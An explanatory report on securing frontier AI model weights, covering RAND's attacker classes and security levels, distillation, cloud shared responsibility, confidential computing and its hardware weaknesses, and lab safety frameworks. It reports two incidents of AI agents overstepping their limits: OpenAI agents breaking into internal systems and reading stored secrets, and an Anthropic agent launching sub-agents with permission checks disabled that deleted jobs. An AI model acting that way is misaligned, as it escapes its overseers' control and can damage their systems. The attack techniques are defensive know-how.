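# Securing AI model weights: how developers, cloud providers and intelligence agencies divide the work

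## What are model weights, who might steal them, and who has access to them?

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. A developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google starts with a network of numbers set more or less at random, passes huge quantities of text and other data through it, and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the output. When training ends, the company has the final numbers in one or more files. Companies that build models at or near the highest current capability (frontier developers, or labs) mostly keep these files secret and sell answers computed from them. Other companies publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight models.

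Weight security means stopping anyone from copying the secret files, and several kinds of organisation divide the work. Developers decide which employees and programs can reach the weights. Cloud providers, which rent out computing from very large data centres, control many of the machines and buildings. Intelligence agencies know things about foreign spies that a company cannot find out. Much of their shared vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the US research organisation RAND that drew on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff at frontier labs and national security officials.

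### Why a copy is enough

Almost everything costly about making a model goes into its weights: the computing, the data and the engineers' improvements to the method. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs and, to run the model, needs only computing power and the architecture. RAND put the computing at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The architecture, which is the layout of the network that the weights fit into, is a much smaller secret. Many employees know it, and a thief might be able to work it out from the structure of the weights.

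The size of model weights is the defender's one natural advantage. Frontier models run to terabytes, which take time to copy over a network. Sending one terabyte takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second. An egress limit, which caps how fast data can leave the protected system, would stretch that to about three months if set at one megabit per second, giving a security team a chance to notice. RAND's experts argued heatedly over egress limits. Some said they were very useful and caused almost no disruption, while others called them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work.

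A lab that serves a model over the internet can refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse, close accounts and fix faults for every user at once. None of these controls apply to someone running their own copy. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe how users of open-weight models can retrain them to remove the safeguards, and they expect a thief could do the same to a stolen model. The stolen model would usually be more capable too, since closed models outperform open ones on average.

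No one can recall a stolen copy of the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks of released weights as spreading "internationally and irreversibly". Hosting sites can take a published model down, which stops casual users, but anyone who saved it can keep it or post it elsewhere. If a foreign intelligence service keeps a copy on its own machines, there is no hosting site to ask. The owner also still has the original, so no missing file would reveal the theft.

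A stolen model's advantage over freely available ones fades with time. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the leading closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones, so a thief willing to wait could download something comparable for free. This is a fair argument against spending heavily to guard old models. It is much weaker for the newest model if the worry is what a hostile state could do with it during that year.

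### Distillation and stolen ideas

Distillation, which is often confused with weight theft, is training a new model on another model's outputs. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) also includes learning about the original model's reasoning in its description. In September 2026, US agencies accused six China-based firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

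A distiller imitates a model without access to the file that holds its weights. It can use the same service as paying customers, ask a very large number of questions, and train its own model on the answers. The quality of the imitation depends partly on the distiller's own model, chips and engineers. Locked server rooms don't prevent this, but identity checks on customers, limits on how much one account can ask, and monitoring for odd patterns of questions may help. RAND counts distillation among its 38 ways to steal weights because its scope includes "mimicry" of the weights as well as copying, so at least one of the 38 yields something other than the weights.

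Research ideas are harder to protect than weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study that extends the 2024 work, point out that weights are stored in one kind of place, while ideas are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. Experts at their workshop thought that even the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Such ideas are very valuable because better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

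Stolen weights and stolen training methods are also worth different things to different thieves. Weights give the thief a working model straight away, but only that model. A training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and staff to use it. But whoever holds the weights can learn some of the methods from them, which is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat weight security as a prerequisite for protecting ideas.

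### Who might try

RAND sorts its 38 attack vectors, or methods of getting at weights, into nine categories. Four are the ordinary business of hacking:

- running unauthorised code on a machine
- stealing credentials
- breaking the system that controls access
- going round that system, for instance by finding a forgotten and less protected copy

The others are attacks specific to AI software, access to isolated networks or to the signals that equipment gives off, physical entry, compromise of suppliers, and human intelligence. Human intelligence covers bribery, extortion and planting a spy among the job applicants. Physical entry ranges up to armed break-in and military takeover. An attack can also be cheap, since a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

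RAND's team listed a method of attack if it found evidence that the method had worked in the real world, if several experts vouched for cases that never became public, or if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely. Most importantly, each category on the list is a separate way to steal the weights, so a lab with excellent software security still has bad security if an administrator can be bribed.

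RAND then grades attackers by what it calls operational capacity and defines a security level for each grade. The table summarizes these definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint.

| Attacker class | People and time | Budget | Typical examples | Matching level, and what it must withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1: amateur attempts |
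| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2: most opportunistic attacks by professionals |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or one insider | $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: criminal groups and insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies | SL4: most standard operations by leading state groups |
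| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | SL5: most of those top-priority operations |

The same state can appear in both of the last two rows. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. Whether a lab needs SL4 or SL5 therefore depends on how badly a government wants its weights, which can change with each new model.

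The requirements rise steeply across RAND's security levels. SL2 does not address insider threats, though RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. At SL5, all weights except the copies that serve customers are kept on a completely isolated network. RAND says that systems at the lower four levels "can likely thwart" their attackers, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was out of reach and that achieving it would probably require help from the national security community. The SL5 Standard is a later attempt to write a specification for that level.

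The scale's lower levels are more trustworthy than its upper ones. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed on fundamentals about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously slow an OC5 operation. The upper levels are therefore considered opinion, and nobody has tested them publicly. The most useful finding for a lab may be that eight of the 38 attack methods are probably beyond OC1 to OC3 attackers but within reach of states. A company that has planned only for criminals may not have thought about them.

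Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, conclude from interviews and a workshop with industry and government leaders that labs face state threats no single company can handle alone. Several of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing to labs and governments, and would gain if their advice were followed. They disclose this, and Bengio and colleagues, who have no such stake as a group, make a similar point. They say private companies may lack the resources and information to protect themselves, since they cannot see governments' classified intelligence.

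### From the training run to the customer

RAND distinguishes five settings where a lab must protect its weights: training, research, internal use, service to the public, and installation at a customer's site. Following one model through these settings shows how many people could get access to its weights.

Training happens on thousands of specialised chips in a data centre. The software saves a snapshot of the weights at intervals so that a breakdown does not wipe out the whole run, and a late snapshot is nearly as valuable as the finished model. The lab's training engineers can reach these snapshots, and so can the administrators who manage its accounts and storage. If the lab rents its machines, some of the cloud provider's staff control the underlying software. The building may belong to another company, whose guards and technicians can physically reach the servers. The makers of the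 chips, servers and network equipment supply built-in software that runs before the lab's own. They don't need to enter the building, because their equipment can arrive with a flaw or a deliberate back door already in it. RAND's benchmark for SL3 also covers the suppliers of the air conditioning.

A lab can have many hosts. Anthropic has taken capacity from Amazon, Google and Broadcom and rented a large data centre tied to Elon Musk's operations, according to *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO*, from the news aggregator Particle News. Such contracts do not reveal which buildings hold weights, but they show that a lab's hosts can include its competitors, since Google and Musk's companies both build rival models.

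After training, researchers adjust the model, test it and study how it works. The dispute over how many people should have access to the weights centres on this work. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them is in the low tens, while others thought so deep a cut unnecessary or unworkable. A partial solution is to give researchers an interface that lets them run and modify the model without being able to read the weights file. RAND says most work with weights does not need free access to all of them.

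Once the company puts the model to work internally, its insiders include software as well as people. AI agents are models that carry out tasks on their own by using tools and running programs. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI's own agents had broken into the company's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets (credentials such as passwords and access keys) while also attacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Axios' account does not mention weights, but intruders use credentials to move from one system to the next, and a vetting process designed for employees does not cover a program that already works inside the company.

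A popular model runs on many servers at once, often in several places, and each group of servers needs a copy of the weights in memory. Customers send questions and receive answers, but normally have no access to the weights themselves. Ordinary encryption protects the weights in storage and in transit, but the chips have to work on decrypted numbers, which the operator of the machines, or anyone else with enough control over the hardware, might read. Confidential computing, which uses hardware that keeps data encrypted and isolated even while in use, is meant to prevent the operator from doing so. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured it, but in mid-2024 RAND found that it was not yet ready for production.

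Developers have the least oversight of weights installed at a customer's own site. A government agency that wants to use a model on a classified network, cut off from the internet, needs a copy of the weights inside that network. The agency's administrators and contractors can then access the machines that hold the copy, but the developer's security staff may lack the clearance to inspect them.

Five US public bodies have a part in protecting this chain:

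- The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own national security systems.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the civilian agency that helps companies defend their networks.
- The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates espionage and computer crime inside the country.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, tests frontier models.
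- The Director of National Intelligence coordinates the intelligence agencies.

### What has been stolen so far

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. In 2024, RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, Meta's language model in 2023, and perhaps a second, a Mistral model in early 2024. Both statements can be true if a leak is different from a theft. Meta had been sharing its model with approved researchers, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer. Neither leak required anyone to break into the developer's data centre. The leaks are good evidence about the risk of sharing copies of the weights, but they don't help much in judging the risk from spies.

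No confirmed theft appears to have become public since. The closest case in 2026 was an intrusion that SiliconANGLE (2026) covered in April. Members of an online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model not open to the public. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group combined that person's credentials with details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training start-up, to locate the model. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity went beyond the contractor's environment. By this account, the intruders used the model but did not copy it, so the company could still cut off their access. They needed only a login and some leaked information, which puts them far below OC5.

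The absence of publicly known thefts is good evidence that weights have not been leaked publicly, but very weak evidence that no state has stolen them. Criminals who want to sell a model, or activists who want to publish it, have to show that they have it, while a state that wants the model for its own use has every reason to keep the theft secret. Suppose someone starts with a 20 per cent estimate that a state has already copied some lab's weights, and thinks 90 per cent of such thefts would stay hidden. Public silence should lower that estimate only to about 18 per cent. If only 10 per cent would stay hidden, as might be true of thieves who mean to publish, the same silence would lower it to about 2 per cent. These inputs are made up to illustrate the difference.

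The lack of any recorded theft is not evidence that theft has happened, either. It could equally mean that defences are sound or that nobody capable has yet made a serious attempt. The labs and the intelligence agencies are best placed to know, but both have reasons to keep quiet. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Even the labs and agencies may find out late, because most long-running intrusions by such attackers last for years before anyone discovers them.

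## What can AI developers do on their own, and where do their incentives fall short?

The developer alone decides who may read the weights, how much each employee knows about the company's methods, how closely to watch insiders, where to keep copies, and how much to slow research for the sake of security. A cloud provider can offer safer machines and an intelligence agency can offer warnings, but neither can decide how many OpenAI researchers may access the weights of the company's next model.

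### Access, insiders and storage

In February 2026 Anthropic published a list of ten controls on its weights. A second employee must approve any request for access, and only company devices on an approved list can log in to the systems that hold the weights. Staff with privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour, so a stolen session soon expires. Other controls cap how fast data can leave sensitive networks and reject commands from outside approved locations, even those with valid credentials. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company has also cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that contain weights.

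Measures like these work well against an outsider with one stolen password and less well against two colleagues who collude. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's later report, points out that Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls, but redacted the caveats and did not say which six they applied to. That is reasonable, since a list of weak spots would help an attacker, but nobody outside the company can check how strong the controls are.

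AI agents are among the insiders that a lab has to watch. One incident in the August report began when an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The company was not logging this employee's use of AI. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs disappeared. It thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to check. If an agent or employee had copied weights instead, nothing would have disappeared to alert the company. By January 2027, Anthropic wants to keep central records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems.

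Contractors outnumber employees, and the lab knows them less well. About 50,000 people at outside vendors gave feedback on Anthropic's models, and only the vendors had vetted them, ai.rud.is reports. In April 2026 a few such contractors exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, a password that lets a program use a model. This gave them access to several models, including Mythos Preview, which they could use for about two weeks. (This may be the same incident as the one in which forum members got into that model that month.) The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the contractors took no weights. That is a good argument for letting most people use a model through an interface instead of giving them the weights file.

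Where a developer stores its model weights depends partly on where it sells access to its models. As of February 2026, Anthropic sold its main models directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It also offered a government version on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where it did not monitor use. Each new channel brings in customers but also adds machines that have to hold the weights. Anthropic says protection is getting harder partly because it is expanding across providers with uneven security.

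Stronger security can also slow research. Anthropic has started to test how much productivity it would lose by working on an isolated network, as SL5 requires. It built a prototype of its main research workflows under extreme security and ran workloads inside it, but published no figure for the loss with its October 2026 update. The full loss is probably larger than the test showed, because the prototype lacked matching physical security. In May, Anthropic had said that early discussions left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, though it now plans to run some models for users in isolated environments soon.

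### Research ideas are harder to contain

The measures described so far protect the file of weights, but the training methods behind it can be described in far less data. The egress limit that would delay the theft of a terabyte of weights for three months would let through a two-page description of a new training method, perhaps ten kilobytes, in under a tenth of a second. Network controls also wouldn't stop someone from sharing the method in conversation or photographing it on a screen.

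Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal or leak such ideas. The experts they consulted rated the methods that work through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker. Many of these methods don't involve a crime, as when a researcher gives away too much in a conference talk or over dinner with a friend at another lab.

Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing up knowledge so that few people hold all of it. They set out five insight security levels to match the five for weights. The first two are ordinary good practice, and many labs may already meet them. The third adds formal rules for classifying information, an insider-threat programme and checks on suppliers. At the top two levels, researchers would work in isolated rooms shielded against stray electronic signals and accept limits on their travel and communication, and the company would probably need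 government help with vetting staff.

Those top levels would hurt research more than the equivalent protection for weights, because researchers can do most of their work without reading the weights file but can't easily do it without knowing one another's results. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a lab could sensibly aim for level 4 on weights and level 2 on ideas if it thinks attackers are mainly after the weights. Anthropic has made a small move towards dividing knowledge by promising, since July 2026, the fully unredacted version of its risk reports to at least 200 employees. Previously, all staff with regular clearance received it.

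### What the labs promise

Labs usually publish their commitments on weight security in a frontier safety framework, which is a company's policy for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic's is the most explicit of those discussed here about which attackers it expects to stop. Its current best models get a set of protections called ASL-3, which Anthropic designed to resist cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It excludes three groups:

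- state programmes that specifically target the company
- around ten non-state groups with state-level resources
- "sophisticated insiders"

The third exclusion, sophisticated insiders, covers anyone who has persistent access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process weights. Because Anthropic's definition depends only on access, even a fairly junior engineer could qualify. RAND's SL3 is supposed to withstand insiders as well as criminal groups, so Anthropic's promise falls short of SL3 on this point, whatever its controls achieve in practice. In August 2026 Anthropic still excluded sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers, and said that no frontier developer could stop them.

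Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For the industry, it recommends roughly SL4 security once models can stand in for the scarce experts needed to design new biological or chemical weapons, or can automate AI research. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations on its own. It does promise to delay development if it has a clear lead and can't yet argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its closest competitors can make that argument and it has not matched them. Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate research as soon as early 2027, before the July 2027 target date for its main security hardening programme.

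OpenAI ties security to how dangerous a model is. Under its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the company will not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A "Critical" model also requires safeguards during development. High capability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement triggers security controls, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique by AI Lab Watch. AI Lab Watch wants OpenAI to state which attackers it plans to resist and which it doesn't, as Anthropic does, and says OpenAI has declined to share past security incidents.

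Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting this framework in August 2026, after deciding that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. The distinction between High and Critical matters for Astra. If a model is dangerous enough to need protection during development, securing it only at launch is months too late, because a thief can steal a snapshot from the training run.

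The 2025 frameworks of three other developers set quite different security standards. Google DeepMind recommended security around RAND's SL2 for several dangerous capabilities, rising to SL4 for a model that could automate AI research. Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models against theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable, which gives it wide discretion. xAI claimed its security was good enough to stop a motivated non-state attacker.

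Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave each company a percentage on each criterion, with quotations and reasons. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere lowest at 8, and the median was 18. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54, so most of the gap between the median and that figure comes from commitments that a competitor has already made.

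These scores are a fairly weak measure of weight security, though, because they cover every kind of catastrophic risk, and protection against theft is one part of one of the four areas in the criteria. Stelling and colleagues also scored written commitments rather than practice, so a lab with excellent security and a vague policy would score badly. Anthropic and OpenAI have both since revised their policies or begun to. The finding about wording probably matters more than the totals. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and it is hard to show that a company has broken that kind of commitment.

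### Why a lab might buy too little security

A lab whose weights are stolen bears only part of the damage, because a hostile state could use the model to attack hospitals or power grids. Economists call harm that falls on others an externality, and a company that weighs only its own costs and benefits will spend too little on preventing it.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a security programme costs $2 billion and cuts the chance of theft from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. Suppose also that a theft would cost the firm $10 billion and everyone else $50 billion.

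| | Firm alone | Everyone, including the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if a thief takes the weights | $10 billion | $60 billion |
| Expected saving from the programme (8% of the loss) | $0.8 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Cost of the programme | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Net result | $1.2 billion worse off | $2.8 billion better off |

The firm declines the programme, although it would be worth more to society than it costs. Even managers who are neither careless nor greedy would make this choice if they did the calculations that shareholders expect of them.

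The same firm would still buy plenty of cheaper security. If spending $0.2 billion earlier had cut the chance of theft from 30 per cent to 10 per cent, it would have reduced the firm's expected loss by $2 billion. The argument therefore implies that labs will deal with common threats that are cheap to counter, but stop before buying the expensive protection needed against states.

Competition makes this worse because money and researchers' time spent on security are not available for the next model, and because a thief can turn to another lab. Suppose two labs hold equally capable models and each faces an independent 10 per cent chance of theft. The chance that a thief gets at least one of the models is 19 per cent. If one lab cuts its own risk to 2 per cent, the combined chance falls only to about 12 per cent, and it may hardly fall at all if the thief switches targets. This gives a single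 lab a fair reason to hesitate, but it is a stronger reason for labs to improve security together.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, examined seven American systems of security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The bodies that set up these systems believed that market forces alone had not produced adequate safeguards. The study also rates the security that self-regulation would achieve as low, even with some government help. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the regulators may have been wrong about the market, and the rating is the researchers' judgement.

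The opposing case is that labs have strong reasons of their own to protect their weights. The weights are a lab's most valuable property, and a public theft would embarrass it in front of customers, investors and governments. In the example above, the firm would pay for the programme, even if it ignored the harm to others, if it expected a theft to cost it more than $25 billion. A company whose whole business depends on a few models might well expect that.

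But this incentive is much stronger when the theft becomes public and the thief competes with the lab. Foreign intelligence services are the hardest attackers to stop, yet one that runs a stolen model on its own machines takes few customers from the lab, and the public may never hear of the theft, which would spare the lab's reputation. If half of the firm's $10 billion loss were damage to its reputation, and nine in ten thefts stayed secret, the expected loss from a theft would drop to $5.5 billion, and the programme would save the firm only $0.44 billion.

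ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic expects weight theft to become more attractive by comparison as labs check customers more strictly and make distillation harder. A lab that strengthens those defences could therefore face more attempts to steal its weights.

### Security under competition

Anthropic's shift of staff to security in April 2026 is the best evidence that labs will invest in security voluntarily. Its security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. Researchers also rotated from training models to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had returned by early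 summer. This was a real sacrifice for a company competing with other labs, but the account is Anthropic's own and appeared a month after it disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems.

OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) in August 2026 while it strengthened safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The pause followed the Hugging Face breach, and the main worry was what OpenAI's own models might do. It is therefore good evidence that a lab will slow down after a public embarrassment, but weaker evidence that a lab will slow down to prevent a theft nobody would notice.

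In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers its ASL-3 standard was meant to stop. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat it had in mind involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a technique for bypassing the safeguards than from theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. This reasoning is sensible for terrorists, but it doesn't address a foreign state that recruits one of those few employees and keeps the model for itself.

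Competition had its clearest effect in February 2026, when Anthropic revised its policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how the first version committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. The new version replaced that commitment with company plans and separate recommendations for the industry. Anthropic said competition was the reason, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, which is a much weaker commitment than the original.

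Anthropic therefore weakened a promise in its policy in February and strengthened its defences in April. Either change would be misleading alone, since the first would suggest that security was getting worse and the second that market incentives were sufficient. Both fit the worked example. Under competitive pressure, Anthropic still bought a great deal of security when it saw a danger to itself, but four months later it continued to list the most capable states among the attackers it could not promise to stop.

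## Which protections depend on the cloud provider?

A lab that rents its computers sets the rules for who may open the file of weights. Its cloud provider controls who may enter the server room, chooses the servers, employs the technicians who repair them, and runs the software that keeps customers' work separate. If the provider gets one of these wrong, the lab's own access rules may not protect the weights.

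### Dividing the layers

Cloud contracts divide security between the provider and the customer under a "shared responsibility" model. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes AWS, Amazon's cloud business, responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer responsible for security "in" the cloud. Customers who rent a virtual machine (a share of a physical server that behaves like a separate computer) must update its operating system, maintain their applications and configure the firewall. AWS handles everything beneath the operating system, including the building. For services such as file storage, AWS also runs the operating system, and the customer manages the data, its encryption and the permissions.

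NSA's *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024) warns that customers tend to think the cloud provider protects more than it does. Cloud platforms automatically carry out a customer's instructions, including careless ones, and the provider is not responsible for noticing when an intruder exploits a customer's mistake. A lab that leaves a snapshot of its weights readable by the whole company should not expect the provider to warn it.

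The table applies this division to a lab that rents virtual machines.

| Layer | Who controls it | Where responsibility is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Building | The provider, or its landlord | The lab depends on guards it did not hire |
| Staff | Each company vets its own | Neither knows much about the other's insiders |
| Network | The provider runs the equipment, and the lab sets its own firewall rules | Who watches traffic between the chips inside a cluster |
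| Firmware (software built into the equipment) | Manufacturers write it, and the provider installs it | Who checks it for tampering |
| Virtual machines | The provider runs the layer that separates customers, and the lab runs the system inside its own machines | Each has to fix flaws in its own half |
| Encryption keys | Either, depending on the option the lab picks | Who could use a key without the other knowing |
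| Application and access list | The lab | Whether the provider would report odd behaviour |

Firmware is probably the most worrying item in the table. Each server has a small computer on its motherboard, called a baseboard management controller, which administrators use to restart the server, update its firmware and change how it starts up. It works independently of the operating system, so the lab's security software may not detect an intruder there. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) points out that malicious firmware can also survive a complete reinstallation of the system.

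The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, reviewed widely used standards in *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) and found gaps even at sites where one company owns everything. An intruder in the management systems can spread across a whole cluster. Traffic between accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models, may be too heavy for the usual monitoring tools. The standards also don't adequately cover training snapshots. These gaps are harder to close when a lab and a cloud provider share the site, because the provider may not know which of the lab's files are snapshots and the lab may not know who can log in to the management controllers.

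A lab can't easily check the provider's protections for itself. The NSA notes that customers usually can't test the underlying infrastructure and have to rely on outside assessors. A lab that spends billions of dollars with one provider can presumably negotiate more access than an ordinary customer, but the terms of such deals are mostly private.

### Who holds the keys

Encryption protects stored weights only from people who can't get the key. NSA and CISA's *Use Secure Cloud Key Management Practices* (2024) describes several ways to manage keys. The provider can create and manage them, which is convenient but leaves the customer almost no control. For more control, the customer can set the rules for keys inside the provider's system, perhaps on a dedicated tamper-resistant device. The customer can also keep the keys in its own system or with a second provider.

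Customers rely least on the provider when they encrypt everything before uploading it and never give the provider a key. This works well for a backup copy of the weights, but not for running the model, because the chips need the decrypted weights. NSA and CISA say this approach is incompatible with nearly every cloud service for much the same reason.

Cloud providers often "erase" data by destroying the key that decrypts it, but NSA and CISA warn that many guarantee the key's destruction only after several months. Until then, a lab that has left a provider or retired a model should assume that someone could still recover the old weights.

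### Confidential computing, step by step

Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights while the model runs. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe a version that combines Intel processors with Nvidia accelerators. *EnclaveX* (2026) explains how the chips prove their identity, and *Amulet* (2025) gives the order of steps for a model on a user's own device. A lab could protect weights on a rented server in much the same way:

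1. The server starts the lab's software in a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts this machine's memory with keys that the provider's software never holds, and the accelerator starts in its own protected mode.
2. The processor takes a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it. The accelerator signs a report on its own state, which includes a fresh random number from the lab so that nobody can reuse an old report. This process is called attestation.
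3. The lab's key server checks that the signatures trace back to the chip makers and that the fingerprint matches software the lab has approved.
4. If both checks pass, the protected machine downloads the encrypted weights, and the key server sends it the key over a secure connection.
5. The protected machine decrypts the weights and passes them over an encrypted link to the accelerator, which decrypts them again and runs the model.

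A provider's administrator who controls the layer beneath the virtual machines can still shut down or disconnect the server, but should not be able to read the weights or alter the software unnoticed. The lab loses much of this protection if the provider runs the key server, because the provider then decides who gets the key.

The weights may be unencrypted while they are in the accelerator's memory. *CloakLM* (2026) describes them as stored there as plain numbers behind an access control, because encrypting that memory would slow every calculation too much. Asad and Grunseid describe the memory as encrypted, but they measured speed and did not audit security.

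Confidential computing also doesn't protect against mistakes in the lab's own software. If the lab approves a program with a flaw that lets customers download files, the program will pass attestation and still leak the weights. A malicious version will also pass if an employee with the authority to approve it does so.

### What it costs and where it stops working

Confidential computing has become more practical since RAND judged it not ready in 2024. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, ran the same workloads with and without it on one server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. Well-configured services lost about 1 to 3 per cent of their speed. Standard software without the right settings lost 30 to 40 per cent, so a lab that turned the protection on without adjusting those settings could wrongly conclude that it was too slow to use.

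Training on the eight chips took 10 to 13 per cent longer, because the chips exchange far more data and have to encrypt all of it. That would add at least $100 million to a training run with $1 billion of computing. The cost could be much higher, because frontier training uses thousands of chips across many servers, and the benchmark covers only one server. The protection blocks the fast direct route between the network and the chips' memory, so data has to go through each server's main processor. A newer hardware standard should eventually restore the direct route, but the equipment tested did not yet support it.

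Confidential computing is fairly convincing for serving a model to customers but much less so for a large training run, which produces the newest and most valuable weights. Gekker and colleagues report that Microsoft and OpenAI, and Amazon and Anthropic, are working on confidential systems for serving models, but that there is a substantial gap between demonstrations and production. Labs still need ways to manage keys at scale and to investigate incidents inside machines that nobody is supposed to be able to inspect.

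Physical access is a more basic limit. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for under $1,000 that sits between a server's memory and its circuit board, and used it to recover secret keys that Intel processors use for attestation. They could then run work without any protection and also pass Nvidia's attestation check. Intel's response, *TEE.fail* (2025), repeats that its technology is not meant to stop physical attacks of this type.

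The attack works because the processor always encrypts the same data at the same memory address in the same way, so an observer can match patterns. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a second attack from 2025 exploits the same weakness, and fixing it requires new hardware. Both attacks require someone to install a device on the machine, so servers in a well-guarded data centre are safer than servers in a stranger's office. But guards don't stop software-only attacks like the one described in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), which extracted a root secret from an older AMD server chip.

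A stolen attestation key is also dangerous far from the server it came from. A thief could buy a machine, extract its attestation key, and use it to make an unprotected computer look genuine. If the lab's key server accepts any genuine Intel chip, it might send that computer the decryption key for the weights. A sensible defence, which some users of the technology are adopting, is to accept only specific processors known to be in secure buildings. But the lab again has to trust the provider, this time to say where its processors are.

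It matters a great deal for weight security whether the lab has to trust a few guarded technicians or every administrator who can log in remotely, so Chuang and colleagues are a little too pessimistic when they conclude that users "must ensure they trust their cloud". *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes confidential computing services as essentially joint products of chip makers and cloud operators, and the lab has to trust both.

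### Egress limits: a worked example

A thief who can read the weights must still copy them out of the data center. The provider runs the network outside the lab's virtual machines, so it can cap how much data leaves. That cap can hold even if an intruder has taken over the lab's administrator accounts, provided those accounts can't raise it. Requiring both the lab and the provider to approve any increase would be better still.

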